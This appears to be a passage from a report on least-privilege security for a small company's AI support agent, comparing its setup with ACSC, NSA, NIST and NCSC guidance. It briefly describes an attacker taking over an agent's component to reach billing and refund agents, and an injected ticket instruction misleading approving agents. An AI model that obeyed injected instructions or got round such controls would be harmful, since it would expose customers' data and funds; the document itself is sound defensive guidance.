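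Suppose the valve supplier moves its manuals to `cdn.valves.example`. Mei adds that hostname to the documentation server's list. The new refusal test requests a page from `www.valves.example` and should get a 403. If Mei had added `*.valves.example` instead, the request would go through and the test would fail, revealing the mistake.

A change isn't always worth making. If it takes an hour in total and finishing a ticket by hand takes five minutes, the change saves time only after 12 tickets. If 10 tickets a day need the moved manuals, the company reaches 12 in just over a day. But if one ticket in 200 needs an issue moved to another repository, and 40 tickets arrive a day, reaching 12 takes 60 days, so the company should probably keep the narrow permission.

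Salesforce similarly advises administrators of its MCP servers to start with the most restrictive configuration that meets their needs and expand access only when necessary.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of its examples closely resembles the support agent. An organisation's ticket-handling agent uses a third-party scheduling component with broad access, and permissions approved at start-up are not rechecked. An attacker takes over the component, misuses account functions and then moves to agents that handle billing and refunds.

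The company's setup would limit such an attack. Someone who took over the documentation server would find no database password and no route to the order database. The order server also sets the customer's number again for each ticket instead of relying on an earlier check.

The table compares the setup with recommendations from ASD's ACSC and NSA:

| Recommendation | The support agent | Practical for three people? |
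|---|---|---|
| Keep a registry of agents and deny access to unlisted keys | Access table, checked monthly | Yes, but by hand |
| Give each agent its own identity | Separate database role, GitHub App and AI key | Yes |
| Use short-lived credentials | An hour for issues, a night for tests, 90 days for orders | Partly |
| Log every tool call with its exact arguments | A log that the agent can't change | Yes |
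| Scan for MCP servers without a login | A monthly attempt to list tools from an outside computer | Yes |
| Authenticate both sides of every connection with certificates | HTTPS and access tokens | No |
| Make agents prove that they run unmodified code | Fixed software versions | No |
| Check every request at a central decision point | Checks in each server | Only with a gateway |
| Have several agents approve riskier actions | A person approves them | No |
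| Sign MCP messages | Encrypted connections only | No |

Mutual TLS, in which both sides authenticate with certificates, would require the company to issue and renew a certificate for every program, and the company can't make a supplier's website check one. Proving that code is unmodified usually requires special hardware or support from the cloud provider. Having a second agent approve actions would add to the AI bill, and an injected instruction could mislead both agents if they read the same ticket.

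The recommendation that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is harder to follow. Customers' orders are arguably sensitive, although the database view leaves out addresses and payment details. It is harder to argue that refunds are low-risk, even with a daily limit of $500. To follow the guidance closely, the company can keep Stripe's default of having a person approve every refund.

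NSA's guidance dates from May, before the July revision of MCP. The guidance's warning that users of GitHub's MCP server grant "blanket access" applies to broad tokens, but not to the support agent's token, which covers one repository.

So far, NIST has mostly asked questions about how to set these limits. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invited comments on how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and on how to issue and revoke its keys. They propose a project for larger organisations, using standards such as SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. A company with one support agent can do that work with a spreadsheet. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that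 the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

The NCSC's advice of 20 August is easier for a small company to use. The NCSC recommends a separate identity for each agent, credentials limited to the task and a network that blocks connections by default. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* notes that the NCSC wrote the advice for small and medium organisations as well as large ones. The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

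ASD's ACSC refers readers to lists of risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. To find risks that the access table misses, the three owners could go through one of these lists together and identify which rows each risk affects. They can then write a refusal test for any affected row that doesn't have one for that risk.
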